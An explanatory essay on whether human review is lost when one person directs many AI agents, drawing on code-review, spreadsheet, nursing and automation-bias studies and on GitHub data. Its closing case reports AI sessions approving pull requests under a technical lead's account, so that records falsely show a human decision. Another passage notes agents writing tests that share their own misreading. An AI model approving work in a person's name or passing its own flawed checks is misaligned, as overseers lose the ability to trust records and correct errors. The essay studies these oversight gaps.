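# Loss of human review when one person directs many AI outputs

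## From a team to one person directing AI

Human review means that someone other than the maker checks a piece of work before anyone relies on it. Editors read reporters' copy, senior lawyers read their juniors' briefs, and programmers read each other's changes. Much of this checking was a by-product of the division of labour. A job too big for one person passed through several people, any of whom might notice a mistake. AI systems now let one person finish jobs of that size alone, so mistakes that colleagues used to notice may reach the people who depend on the work.

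Software has some of the clearest cases. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, created OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot), a personal assistant program that takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and carries them out on the user's computer. Mofibo's *The creator of Clawd*, the show notes to a podcast interview with him, reports that he made more than 6,600 commits (saved changes to a program's code) in January 2026.

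Steinberger has not read most of the code he ships. In *Read the code*, manton (2026), who disagrees with this approach, quotes him as saying "most code I don't read". In contrast, manton reads everything AI helps with and finds that skimming takes hardly any time. That may hold at an ordinary pace, but at two minutes a commit, skimming Steinberger's January commits would have taken about seven hours every day.

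### One feature, one person

Steinberger gets this output from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, such as writing and testing a change to a program. He is their operator, the person who sets AI systems their tasks and answers for what they produce. In the interview on Gergely Orosz's podcast, which Versolexis carries as an automatic transcript, Steinberger says that he runs five to ten agents at once on OpenClaw. He discusses a feature with an agent until he likes the plan, tells the agent to build it, and turns to another agent in the meantime. The agent writes tests along with the feature, then runs the "gate", which checks the code's style, builds the program and runs all the tests. If everything passes on his own machine, he merges the change.

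An example from the interview shows how much Steinberger relies on tests. OpenClaw's Mac app could not find a remote server that another part of the program could. Steinberger told an agent to build a small debugging tool that ran the same code, and to keep trying until it had fixed the fault. An hour later the agent reported a timing bug and a wrong setting. He saw no need to look at the fix because, he said, "I trust the validation loop".

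He does care about the structure of the program, watches the code scroll past, and gets suspicious when an agent fails to solve a problem at the first attempt. In *What Changed Since May*, on his blog steipete, he wrote that the models' speed and hard thinking now mostly limit how much software he can create. He did not list reading code as a limit. Other people's review does not make up for the code he leaves unread, since he told Orosz that they discuss architecture and not code on the project's chat server. When an outsider sends in a change, he reads the instructions the outsider gave to an AI more closely than the code, and then rewrites the change with his own agent, so he has also directed the version that goes in.

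### The same feature in a small team

Steinberger built PSPDFKit on the alternative. The company sold other developers a component for displaying PDF files and had more than 40 people when he described its routine in *How We Work at PSPDFKit*. Almost every feature started as a written proposal. Its author wrote down what they knew, asked the colleagues most involved about the rest, and continued the discussion until it settled the major questions. Before anyone wrote the code, this process usually exposed designs that suited the iPhone but would have fitted Android or the web badly.

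The code then arrived as a pull request, a proposed change to a program that its author submits for approval before merging it into the main version. Canadian Digital Service's *Coding is a team activity* (2018) sets out the usual order: copy the main version, make the change, open the pull request, run the automated tests, have a colleague review the code, and merge. The government team expected at least one other developer to approve all code for any system in real use. PSPDFKit's Android team asked for two reviews, so at least three people, including the author, were supposed to look at a change before it was merged.

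Nutrient's *Best Practices When Doing Code Reviews* (Nutrient is PSPDFKit's later name) ranks the questions reviewers should ask by importance. The first is whether the new code is necessary at all. Next come the tests, the design, and whether a stranger could follow the code, with obvious bugs and security problems fifth. The guide also warns that tests do not prove code correct, since their value depends on which tests the writer chose to write, and it asks reviewers to suggest missing ones. That warning applies to Steinberger's gate, because an agent that misreads a request can write code and tests that share the misreading, and the code will then pass.

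None of this shows that OpenClaw is worse software than PSPDFKit's. Steinberger thinks he writes better code now than when he typed it himself, because he has to design everything so that an agent can test it. He also thinks much of the time he used to spend on names and spacing was wasted. This is his own assessment, and no defect count supports it. Orosz advised listeners to be skeptical of the approach because OpenClaw was a project where its creator could take risks.

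Team review was also often less thorough than the routine suggests. Kent Beck, a programmer known for promoting writing tests before code, admits in *Party of One for Code Review!* that he and his colleagues approved each other's pull requests without having had time to understand them. Requests sat for days while everyone forgot the details. Beck now works alone with AI and uses an automatic review tool, whose maker sponsors his newsletter. He values the tool as a thorough checklist but says he would rather have a human partner, partly because he would feel pressure to explain his thinking out loud.

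Steinberger's months of working this way were an extreme case, and the arrangement has since changed. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. According to AI Engineer, the project now has maintainers from several companies. Other programmers have similar habits. The programmer who writes as antirez still reviews AI-written code for the database Redis out of respect for its users, but has come to think that people should look only at the ideas in the code. An OpenAI team has built a product without hand-written code. Willison (2026) notes in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that an AI tool at Anthropic called Claude Tag lands 65% of the product engineering pull requests of the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The figure doesn't show how many of those pull requests a person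 read.

### Formal review and informal checks

A review layer is any point where someone or something other than the producer examines work before it is used. PSPDFKit's two Android reviewers were a review layer, and so is a set of automated tests. The reviewers also provided independent review, which is examination by a person who neither made the work nor directed the AI that made it. It is self-review when the only person who examines AI output is the operator who asked for it, even if the operator reads it carefully.

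These checks are formal because somebody has decided that they should happen, and they usually leave a record. Colleagues also notice much of what they catch through informal peer checks, which are unplanned and come from working with others. In a newsroom, an editor formally approves a story, but the court reporter at the next desk may overhear a name and mention that the judge retired last spring. In a law firm, a partner signs the brief. A paralegal who isn't responsible for checking the law may still be the first to find that a cited case doesn't exist, when printing the cases for the hearing.

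Before agents, a programmer on a software team who wanted to change a colleague's storage system usually had to read the colleague's code and ask questions about it, according to a passage on Willison's weblog (2026). The programmer asked those questions to get the job done, but through them the colleague also learned that a change was coming and had a chance to say that it would break something. Now an agent can read the storage code and explain it, so the colleague may never hear of the change.

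So an organisation can keep every formal review and still lose informal checks. The loss would be hard to see because nobody logs the questions colleagues ask each other across a desk, so most measurements of review, in software and elsewhere, cover only the formal part, such as approved pull requests.

### An experiment with and without a teammate

If one person with AI does work as good as a team's, employers have a reason to stop paying for the team. The best evidence on whether one person with AI can match a team comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues; working paper 2025, journal version 2026), which reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble.

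Between May and July 2024, the researchers ran one-day online workshops in which employees developed ideas, such as new products or packaging, for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned the 791 people in the analysis to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one research and development specialist. Expert evaluators scored the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them. The quality figures below compare each group with people who worked alone without AI, and are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread.

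| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Quality | Average length in words | Share in the top tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person, no AI | 154 | baseline | 381 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 412 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 886 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 925 | 15.0% |

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a person with AI did about as well as a pair without it, and giving that person a teammate made almost no difference to average quality. The teammate may have helped with the very best proposals, since only pairs with AI reached the top tenth reliably more often than the baseline group. AI also improved pairs' work less than individuals' (about 0.15 against 0.37). From this gap, the paper roughly estimates that 60% of the individual's gain came from AI doing some of what a teammate would have done, but it treats that split as only indicative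 because pairs and individuals use AI differently.

The experiment measured the quality of proposals, not whether people caught errors. Nobody planted a false claim to see who would find it, and a proposal with a wrong figure could still score highly if the evaluators liked the idea. The partners in each pair wrote their proposal together, so the design included no independent review. The results support the claim that AI can replace a colleague's contribution to early product ideas, over a single day, between people who mostly did not know each other. The experiment used a 2024 model, and current models are far stronger, so the sizes of the gains are out of date even if their direction holds.

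One result is indirectly relevant to checking. Every person or pair produced five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for those with AI and 20% for a random pick. The paper suggests that AI tends to affirm where a human partner would object, or that people absorb ideas less deeply when an AI helped to produce them. It calls the pairs' advantage small, and the ideas the AI groups chose were still better, because all their ideas were better to begin with. The result hints that people can produce better work without judging it better, but it doesn't measure missed errors.

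Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long as those written without it, as the table shows, and many participants took over three quarters of their text nearly word for word from the AI. Anyone checking those proposals would have had more than twice as much to read, much of it not written by a person.

### The argument

The worry about lost review rests on five premises, each of which evidence could overturn.

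1. Colleagues caught errors that the producer missed. This is false if second readers found little that the author, given the same time, would not have found alone.
2. When one person directs AI, colleagues no longer look. This is false if AI-assisted work still passes another person, formally or informally, about as often as work did before.
3. AI output contains enough errors to matter at the new volume. This is false if errors have become so rare, or so trivial, that even a much larger output contains few worth catching.
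4. One person cannot check that volume with enough time and attention. This is false if operators reviewing their own AI output catch about as large a share of the errors as they and their colleagues used to catch together.
5. Machines do not supply the missing checks. This is false if AI reviewers, automated tests or mathematical proofs catch the kinds of error that colleagues caught.

Therefore more errors escape, an escaped error being one that passes every check and reaches users, readers, patients or a court.

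The conclusion depends on all the premises together, so it is less certain than any one of them. Good enough automatic checks would make it false even if every colleague had stopped reviewing. "More errors" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a higher total or a higher rate. The number of escaped errors is the amount of work, times the errors per unit of work, times the share of errors that no check catches. If a team makes 100 changes a month with 10 errors in them and catches 6, 4 escape. If one operator with agents makes 500 changes a month at half the error rate, there are 25 errors, and if self-review and tests catch 10 of them, 15 escape.

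These numbers are invented, but they show how both sides can be right. The total number of escaped errors nearly quadruples, while the rate falls from 4 to 3 per hundred changes. To hold the total at 4, the operator would have to catch 21 of the 25 errors, or 84%, compared with the team's 60%. Whether the total or the rate matters more depends on the work. Someone who installs a single program cares mostly about the rate, but a court has to deal with every false citation lawyers file, so it must care about the total.

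## What a second person's check catches

Premise 1 is that colleagues caught errors the producer missed. To see what losing them costs, suppose that each item of work starts with e errors on average. The producer catches a share d1 of them, and a colleague then catches a share d2 of whatever is left. The number of errors that escape per item is

e(1 − d1)(1 − d2)

If work starts with one error in every five items, and the producer and then a colleague each catch 60% of the errors that reach them, 0.08 errors per item remain after the producer's check and 0.032 after the colleague's. Without the colleague's check, 2.5 times as many errors remain.

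Assuming the colleague catches 60% is optimistic, because the remaining errors are ones the producer has already missed. If the colleague catches only 30% of them, 0.056 escape, and losing the colleague multiplies escaped errors by about 1.4. The multiplier is always 1/(1 − d2), so it depends only on the share of the producer's missed errors that the colleague catches.

A colleague's general skill is a poor guide to what share of the first person's missed errors they will catch, because that share also depends on how much the two people's missed errors overlap. If each finds 60% of all errors, they could find the same 60%, in which case the colleague adds nothing, or they could miss completely different errors and together catch them all.

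### Pooling what several people find

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, measured how much reviewers' misses overlap, using 60 students and a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The students inspected it alone, then met in 20 groups of three and inspected it again. Individuals caught 63% of the errors and groups caught 83%. If the students' misses had been independent, with each student missing 37%, all three members of a group would have missed the same error only 5% of the time, and the groups would have caught 95%.

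Two other experiments gave similar results. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites one by Johnson and Tjahjono on program code, where individuals caught far fewer errors to begin with. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008), 34 accounting and finance students each worked alone to correct a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. The researchers then took every possible trio of students and counted the errors that at least one member had corrected.

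| What people inspected | One person caught | Three people caught | Three would catch if misses were independent | Errors escaping one person, as a multiple of those escaping three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program code | 23% | 44% | 54% | 1.4 |
| Spreadsheet, 8 errors | 63% | 83% | 95% | 2.2 |
| Spreadsheet, 42 errors | 58% | 81% | 93% | 2.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the other figures. In all three experiments, extra people caught a good deal that one person missed, but less than they would have if each person's misses were independent of the others'.

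The shortfall in Bishop and McDaid's trios comes from the errors, some of which are hard for almost everyone to catch. Bad meetings can't explain it, since those students never met. In an invented example, 96% of people catch each error in an easy half and 30% catch each error in a hard half. One person then catches 63% on average and three people working separately catch 83%, which are exactly Panko's figures. With the same mix, a second person would catch about a third of what the first missed, so removing the second person would leave about 1.5 times as many errors uncaught.

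People can also miss the same errors because they share an idea of what matters. Bishop and McDaid also tested 13 professionals, who corrected 72% of the errors overall but only 17% of the clerical ones, such as misspellings, which most of them thought irrelevant. In an earlier experiment with a nearly identical spreadsheet, students who were warned that there might be spelling mistakes found 66% of the clerical errors. A second professional with the same priorities would not have helped much with the clerical errors, but a similar warning might have.

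One planted error in the same experiment suggests that a producer can't always get the same benefit by looking again. A formula raised a warning above 7,000, although a note on the spreadsheet made clear that the limit was 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals fixed it. Nearly all of them visited the cell exactly twice, and nobody fixed it on the second visit. This evidence comes from a single cell and a handful of people, and in the same data, people who inspected more cells corrected more errors. None of the three experiments gave one person as much time as three people had together, so some of the gain from pooling may come from extra looking.

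The inspectors in the spreadsheet experiments were also strangers to the work. A producer who misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again while checking, so a colleague should be more valuable than a second stranger. But the colleague may know too little about the work to find subtler errors. An operator directing AI may have either problem, because they chose the plan but didn't write the details.

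In Panko's study, groups found no errors in their meetings that a member had not already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found. So most of the benefit seems to come from several people checking separately, and the meeting is only a way to collect what they found. Panko also found that students were overconfident when inspecting alone, so a producer's confidence that they have checked enough is poor evidence that a colleague would find nothing.

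### Reviewed code and later defects

Planted errors show what people can catch when asked to look for them. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied the effects of ordinary review in four releases of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then tested whether the share of changes that were reviewed helped to explain that count, after controlling for factors such as the component's size and earlier defects.

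Components with a smaller share of reviewed changes tended to have more later defects in two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, a typical component would have at least one later defect if less than 60% of its changes were reviewed, according to the statistical model.

In Qt 5.0.0, 18% of fully reviewed components had a later defect, compared with 23% of the rest, and the researchers found no reliable difference. The raw gap was much larger in Qt 5.1.0, at 11% and 35%. Yet this was one of the releases where review coverage was not significantly related to defects once the researchers controlled for other factors, such as the number of people who had made only a few changes to a component. Code that skips review differs from other code in many ways, and it is difficult to tell which of those differences causes the defects.

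McIntosh and colleagues then examined how seriously people had taken review in components with full review. Components where more changes went through without any discussion later had more defects in all three releases that had enough data. In Qt 5.0.0, so did components with more self-approved changes, meaning changes that only their author had approved. The model predicted five additional defects for components where at least 84% of changes were self-approved. Self-approval is the closest thing in these data to self-review by an operator, so this looks like strong support for premise 1.

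The result did not reproduce well. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the Qt data behind *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), an extended version of the earlier study. They found that the apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which variables the analyst kept. For Qt 5.0, a model with the review measures explained 62% of the variation in defects, and a model without them explained 61%. Results for Google's Chrome browser were just as unstable. When they discussed this with McIntosh, he thought that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional measures do.

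Krutauz and colleagues also mapped how the measures relate and found no direct link between review and later defects. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. That could produce the pattern in the original study even if discussion prevented no defects.

Reviewers may still catch defects despite these results. About 98% of the changes in Qt 5.0.0 went through review, so there was little unreviewed work for comparison. If reviewers also take more care over risky files, the most carefully reviewed files will have many defects, and review will look useless. The studies compare more review with somewhat less, whereas the worry about AI is that a colleague's review disappears entirely.

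*A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) found that neither the share of code reviewed during the project nor the amount of discussion helped to explain defects at Sony Mobile. But components with more changes that only the author had tested were more likely to have defects. Of the 23 senior engineers who gave an opinion, 20 agreed that authors may test their own work in a biased way. One engineer defended testing his own changes, saying that only he understood the part well enough to test it. If he was right, a second tester with less knowledge would have caught little.

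### What reviewers comment on

Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, help explain why the effect on defects is so hard to detect. They sorted 570 review comments from Microsoft teams into categories and surveyed 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most common top reason for doing reviews, chosen by 44% of the programmers. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, and most of those concerned small logic errors, such as a case the author had not considered. Six comments raised a high-level problem and five a security problem. Suggestions for cleaner or more readable code made up 29%.

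These percentages suggest that ordinary reviewers catch fewer deep errors than their managers hope. They are not catch rates, though, because nobody counted the defects that reviewers missed, and one comment about security may matter more than fifty about naming.

The reason seems to be how well the reviewer understands the code. Programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review. Reviewers who know the code tend to find subtler problems, while some reviewers admitted that they look only for obvious bugs in other people's code. So d2 can be high for a colleague who works on the same part of the program and close to zero for one who doesn't, even if both approve the change.

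### Nurses who check each other

Hospitals have used second checks for decades. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had a second check compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

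Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, and a second nurse fully checked almost all of them. But only 36 of those checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. A nurse who hears "that's 5 millilitres, right?" has a harder time noticing that the dose should be 0.5 than one who works it out from the prescription.

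For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 would mean no difference, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.21. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. Its result applies to the kind of checking nurses did when the rules required a second person, which took an average of 6.4 minutes per check.

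The result was better when nurses could choose whether to double-check. They double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it, and errors were less likely with those doses (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps nurses ask for a check when they have a specific doubt, and their colleague looks into it. Or more careful nurses may ask more often and would have made fewer errors anyway. The study didn't assign checks at random, so it can't separate these explanations.

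*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double-checking beats single-checking. Only one of the three good-quality studies found a significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. Most studies didn't report whether the checks were independent, so they may have measured the same primed checking that Westbrook and colleagues did.

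A pull request's description can also prime the reviewer. It usually explains what the change does and why it is correct, and the reviewer reads it before the code. If the operator misunderstood the problem and an AI wrote a fluent description based on that misunderstanding, the reviewer starts from the same mistake.

### Two people watching the same machine

Second checkers may also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether a crew of two resists this bias better than one person does. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

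The 144 student participants flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. They kept the aircraft on target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and an automated aid told them when something needed a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct. During the flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

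Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. If each person missed about 31% of such events independently of the other, a pair would miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. A study with 48 crews of each size would probably have detected an improvement that large.

This result has limitations. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so checking was not their only task. Both people had seconds to respond to events, while a colleague reviewing a document can take an hour. The participants were students, although Skitka mentions a parallel study in which pairs of real pilots also made these errors. That study had no solo pilots for comparison. Neither instructions to verify everything nor the word "verify" on the screen made a significant difference.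 Training that explained automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of events they missed.

One possible explanation is social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) defines this as putting less individual effort into a task in a team than alone. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, cited by Skitka, people who had to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

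Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested whether people loaf when they think someone else is also checking an automated system. Participants cross-checked the system while doing other tasks, and some worked alone while others believed that a partner was monitoring it too. Those who believed they had a partner cross-checked less often and were more likely to miss a surprising failure. The effect shrank when people expected feedback on their own monitoring, which suggests that loafing depends partly on whether a miss can be traced to the person responsible.

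*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that earlier experiments found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and that people sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor partner. But a colleague who reviews the output of a competent operator and a good AI has a reliable partner, so these findings give little reason to expect full effort from that colleague.

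Loafing makes d1 and d2 in the formula depend on each other. In the earlier example, each item has 0.2 errors and the colleague catches 30% of those the producer misses. If the producer relies on the colleague and catches only 40% of errors instead of 60%, 0.084 errors per item remain after both checks. A producer who worked alone and caught 60% would leave 0.08, slightly fewer. So a second check can provide no benefit even though the colleague catches real errors every week, and removing it could make some producers more careful.

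Expecting a reader can also make people work better. A manager told Bacchelli and Bird that having to explain code to peers "drives a higher standard of coding", and Beck missed the same pressure when he worked alone with AI. Nobody in these studies measured how large this effect is.

Premise 1 therefore holds for people who check separately and understand what they are checking. If the spreadsheet experiments are a guide, the multiplier is closer to 1.5 than 2.5. There is much less evidence that the premise holds for routine approvals, and an organisation may lose very little if those are the only checks it gives up.

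### Help that leaves no error to count

These studies all measure errors in existing work. Colleagues also help people avoid errors by supplying context, objecting to bad plans, and spreading knowledge of how things work, but none of the studies measures how many errors this prevents.

The spreadsheet experiments excluded context by design. Bishop and McDaid gave everyone a page of rules, including which employees could receive overtime pay. In a real office, only someone in payroll might know that rule, and anyone else could inspect the formula and see nothing wrong. Panko gives the example of a developer who forgets to include one of a company's ten important costs. The total is wrong even if every formula is correct, but a colleague who pays that bill each month would notice the omission.

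Objections are even harder to count. PSPDFKit's written proposals exposed bad designs before any code existed, so there was no defect for a researcher to find later. In the formula, this lowers e, the number of errors that exist before anyone checks. Halving e halves the number of escaped errors whatever d1 and d2 are, but a study that counts only reviewers' catches would miss the errors that a colleague's objections prevented.

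Many of these conversations also go unrecorded. A senior architect at Sony Mobile told Shimagaki and colleagues that his team held regular meetings about code, partly because they could speak Japanese there instead of writing in the review tool. The researchers suspected this was why the amount of written discussion explained so little about defects. At Microsoft, reviewers who needed to understand a change often talked to its author in person.

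Bacchelli and Bird asked about shared knowledge. Programmers said that they learned about the system from reviews, and one added a mailing list as an optional reviewer so that his whole team would hear about a change before he made it. But the researchers didn't track whether what the programmers learned later helped them avoid an error. They also warned that if the author of a change is the only expert on it, nobody else can review it well. An operator who builds a whole part of a program alone with AI creates that situation, and a colleague who reviews the part a year later will know no more about it than a stranger would.

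## How often someone else still checks AI-assisted work

Premise 2 is that colleagues stop checking the work when one person directs AI. Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss proposed changes, called pull requests. These discussions are often public, so researchers can count who commented on each change. The counts can support opposite conclusions about whether colleagues still check the work, depending on which projects a researcher includes and whether the person directing the AI counts as a change's author or its reviewer.

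### Review records in popular projects

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular code repositories on GitHub. Of these pull requests, 84.0% had either no recorded review or reviews only from AI, and 61% had no recorded review at all.

People often don't comment on each other's code either, so this may be weaker support for premise 2 than it looks. Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests from the same repositories. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

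| Who left a recorded review | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In these repositories, 71.1% of agent-written changes received some kind of review, compared with 65.5% of human-written changes. People took part in reviewing nearly the same share of each (30.1% and 30.8%, respectively).

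The 84.0% is so high because of the other repositories, where the dataset had no human-written changes to compare. Subtracting one set of counts from the other shows that people took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agent-written changes there. Perhaps more of those projects have a single maintainer, though Duma and colleagues didn't test this. How much human review a change gets seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote it.

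However, equal participation doesn't show that people checked both kinds of change equally closely. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. The remaining comments include criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Duma and colleagues didn't separate operators from other people, so some of the human participation in agent-written changes may come from operators reviewing their own agents' work.

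The comparison would also miss a decline in human review that affected all code equally. AI reviewers were the only reviewers for more than a third of the human-written changes. If people have stopped reading each other's code because an AI reviewer already comments on it, the rates of human review in the two columns could be the same even though both have fallen.

### Silent approvals

Someone may have checked a pull request even if there is no record of a review. A maintainer can read it, find nothing wrong and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues counted pull requests like this as unreviewed because they couldn't tell them apart from changes that nobody read. Coworkers may also have discussed a change in person, as reviewers at Microsoft often did, and GitHub doesn't record those conversations.

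Reviewers often approve code changes without writing anything. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories, and 62% of the approvals contained no words. In the same repositories, that share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022, after staying flat in the period before. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people on code changes, so it has an interest in making ordinary approval look careless. But it also counted 509 approvals that arrived faster than anyone could have read the change, which are hard to explain as careful reviews that needed no comment.

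Developers may accept a pull request without edits because the code is good, because someone read it and was satisfied, or because nobody read it. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied agent-written pull requests up to August 2025. Only 1,501 of the 6,819 accepted ones, or 22%, had review comments, and on average developers accepted 74.1% without modifying them.

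### Is the operator the author or the reviewer?

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sampled 3,000 public repositories that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, and retrieved 2,860 of them. They sorted merged changes by which people appeared in the review discussion, separating the operator from everyone else. They then calculated the shares for each project and averaged them so that large projects didn't dominate. The last two rows of the table are sums of the rows above.

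| People in the review discussion | Agent-written | Human-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the operator or author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| Second person, if the agent is the author | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Second person, if the operator is the author | 25.4% | 48.0% |

Whether AI has made independent review more common depends on who counts as the author when a programmer asks an agent for a change, reads the result, comments on it and merges it. If the agent is the author, the programmer is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent-written changes had independent review, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent is only a tool, the programmer is reviewing their own work. The 40.1% of agent-written changes reviewed only by the programmer who requested them then count as self-review,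 and only 25.4% had independent review, about half the rate for human-written changes.

Both readings are partly right, because the operator is a fresh reader of only some parts of the work. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to close accounts that have been unpaid for 30 days. If the agent's code also closes accounts that were paid yesterday, the programmer has a good chance of noticing, because they didn't write that line. But suppose the company's contracts give customers 60 days to pay. The code matches the programmer's mistaken request, so they will probably approve it. A colleague who handles contracts might have caught the mistake.

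Programmers in LeadDev's 2026 survey, described below, leaned towards seeing the operator as the owner of the work. When asked who is accountable if one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it.

We can also compare the two columns by counting how many people have worked through the code, without deciding who the author is. Every human-written change has had at least one person's attention, since someone wrote it, and 48.0% had at least two people's. For agent-written changes, the recorded shares are 65.5% for at least one person and 25.4% for at least two. Both shares are lower than for human-written changes, though counting people who read the code without leaving a record would narrow the gap. Agents' changes look better reviewed under the first interpretation only because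 it counts the agent as one of the two examiners.

The loss may still be modest. The spreadsheet experiments suggested that a second person catches about a third of the errors the first one misses. If so, and all else being equal, cutting the share of changes with a second person from 48.0% to 25.4% would raise escaped errors per change by about 9%. If a second person had checked every change, losing that check entirely would raise them by 50%. The increase is smaller here because more than half of the human-written changes in these projects had no second person on record. This calculation assumes that operators check an agent's code as well as programmers check their own, which may not hold for operators who don't read it.

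### More review over time

The averages above cover the whole period since agents became common, and practice changed quickly during it. Agarwal and colleagues followed the projects until February 2026. The share of all agent-written changes merged without human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12%, while the share for human-written changes stayed near 14%. The share of repositories that merged every agent-written change without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13%.

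The early willingness to merge agents' work without looking at it may therefore have been temporary. This is the best evidence against premise 2, but it only shows whether any person reviewed the change, and that person could be the operator. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review of agents' code grew much less. Most of the improvement came from people reviewing changes that would previously have gone unreviewed, rather than from more people joining each review. Individual reviewers may also check less closely as they get used to agents' work, even while more changes are reviewed.

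How often agents' changes go unreviewed varies with the type of change. In projects that merge some changes unreviewed, people skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their restructuring of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes the rates were between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide what to review by how risky it seems. Skipping review of tests is understandable, since a faulty test can't usually break a program by itself, but tests are also used to check later changes.

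The labels are also imperfect because Agarwal and colleagues identified agents from account names, branch names and similar traces. Some "human-written" changes therefore probably contain a lot of AI-written code. If operators review that code less than programmers used to review their own, part of the loss of review appears in the figures for human-written changes. The repositories are also public, and companies may have stricter rules for private code.

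### Seventy-one approvals at a fintech company

Even when a private company requires an approval for every change, the approval may not show that a second person looked at it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes such a case at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds software for analysing loans. The engineering team is Manji, who is the technical lead, and two software engineers. All three use agents, and Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code in parallel.

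From 3 October 2026, the team enforced a rule that every change to the main version needed a passing test run and an approval from an account other than its author's. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to use the approvals as evidence of control. By 16 October there had been 263 merges, not counting routine updates by bots, and every one had a valid approval.

Engineers' accounts approved 192 of the pull requests. Manji's agents had opened 185 of these, so colleagues' accounts were still approving the work even though one person was directing a great deal of AI output. This is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts, at least according to the approval records.

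The other 71 changes came from the engineers' accounts, and the only valid approval on each came from Manji's account. AI sessions had submitted all 71 approvals. A session would review an engineer's pull request, confirm that the tests had passed on the latest version, and approve it while logged in as Manji. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the technical lead, just as it would have if Manji had checked the code personally. Of the 71 changes, 57 also carried signs that an agent had helped to write them.

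Manji had made the decision on some of these 71 changes, and the session only passed it on. Manji left the decision on others to a session with instructions to look for faults. Nobody recorded which were which, so Manji describes them as "71 approvals whose decider cannot be established". Manji could tell that sessions had submitted the approvals only because the transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days, were still on Manji's computer. An auditor looking at GitHub would have seen nothing unusual.

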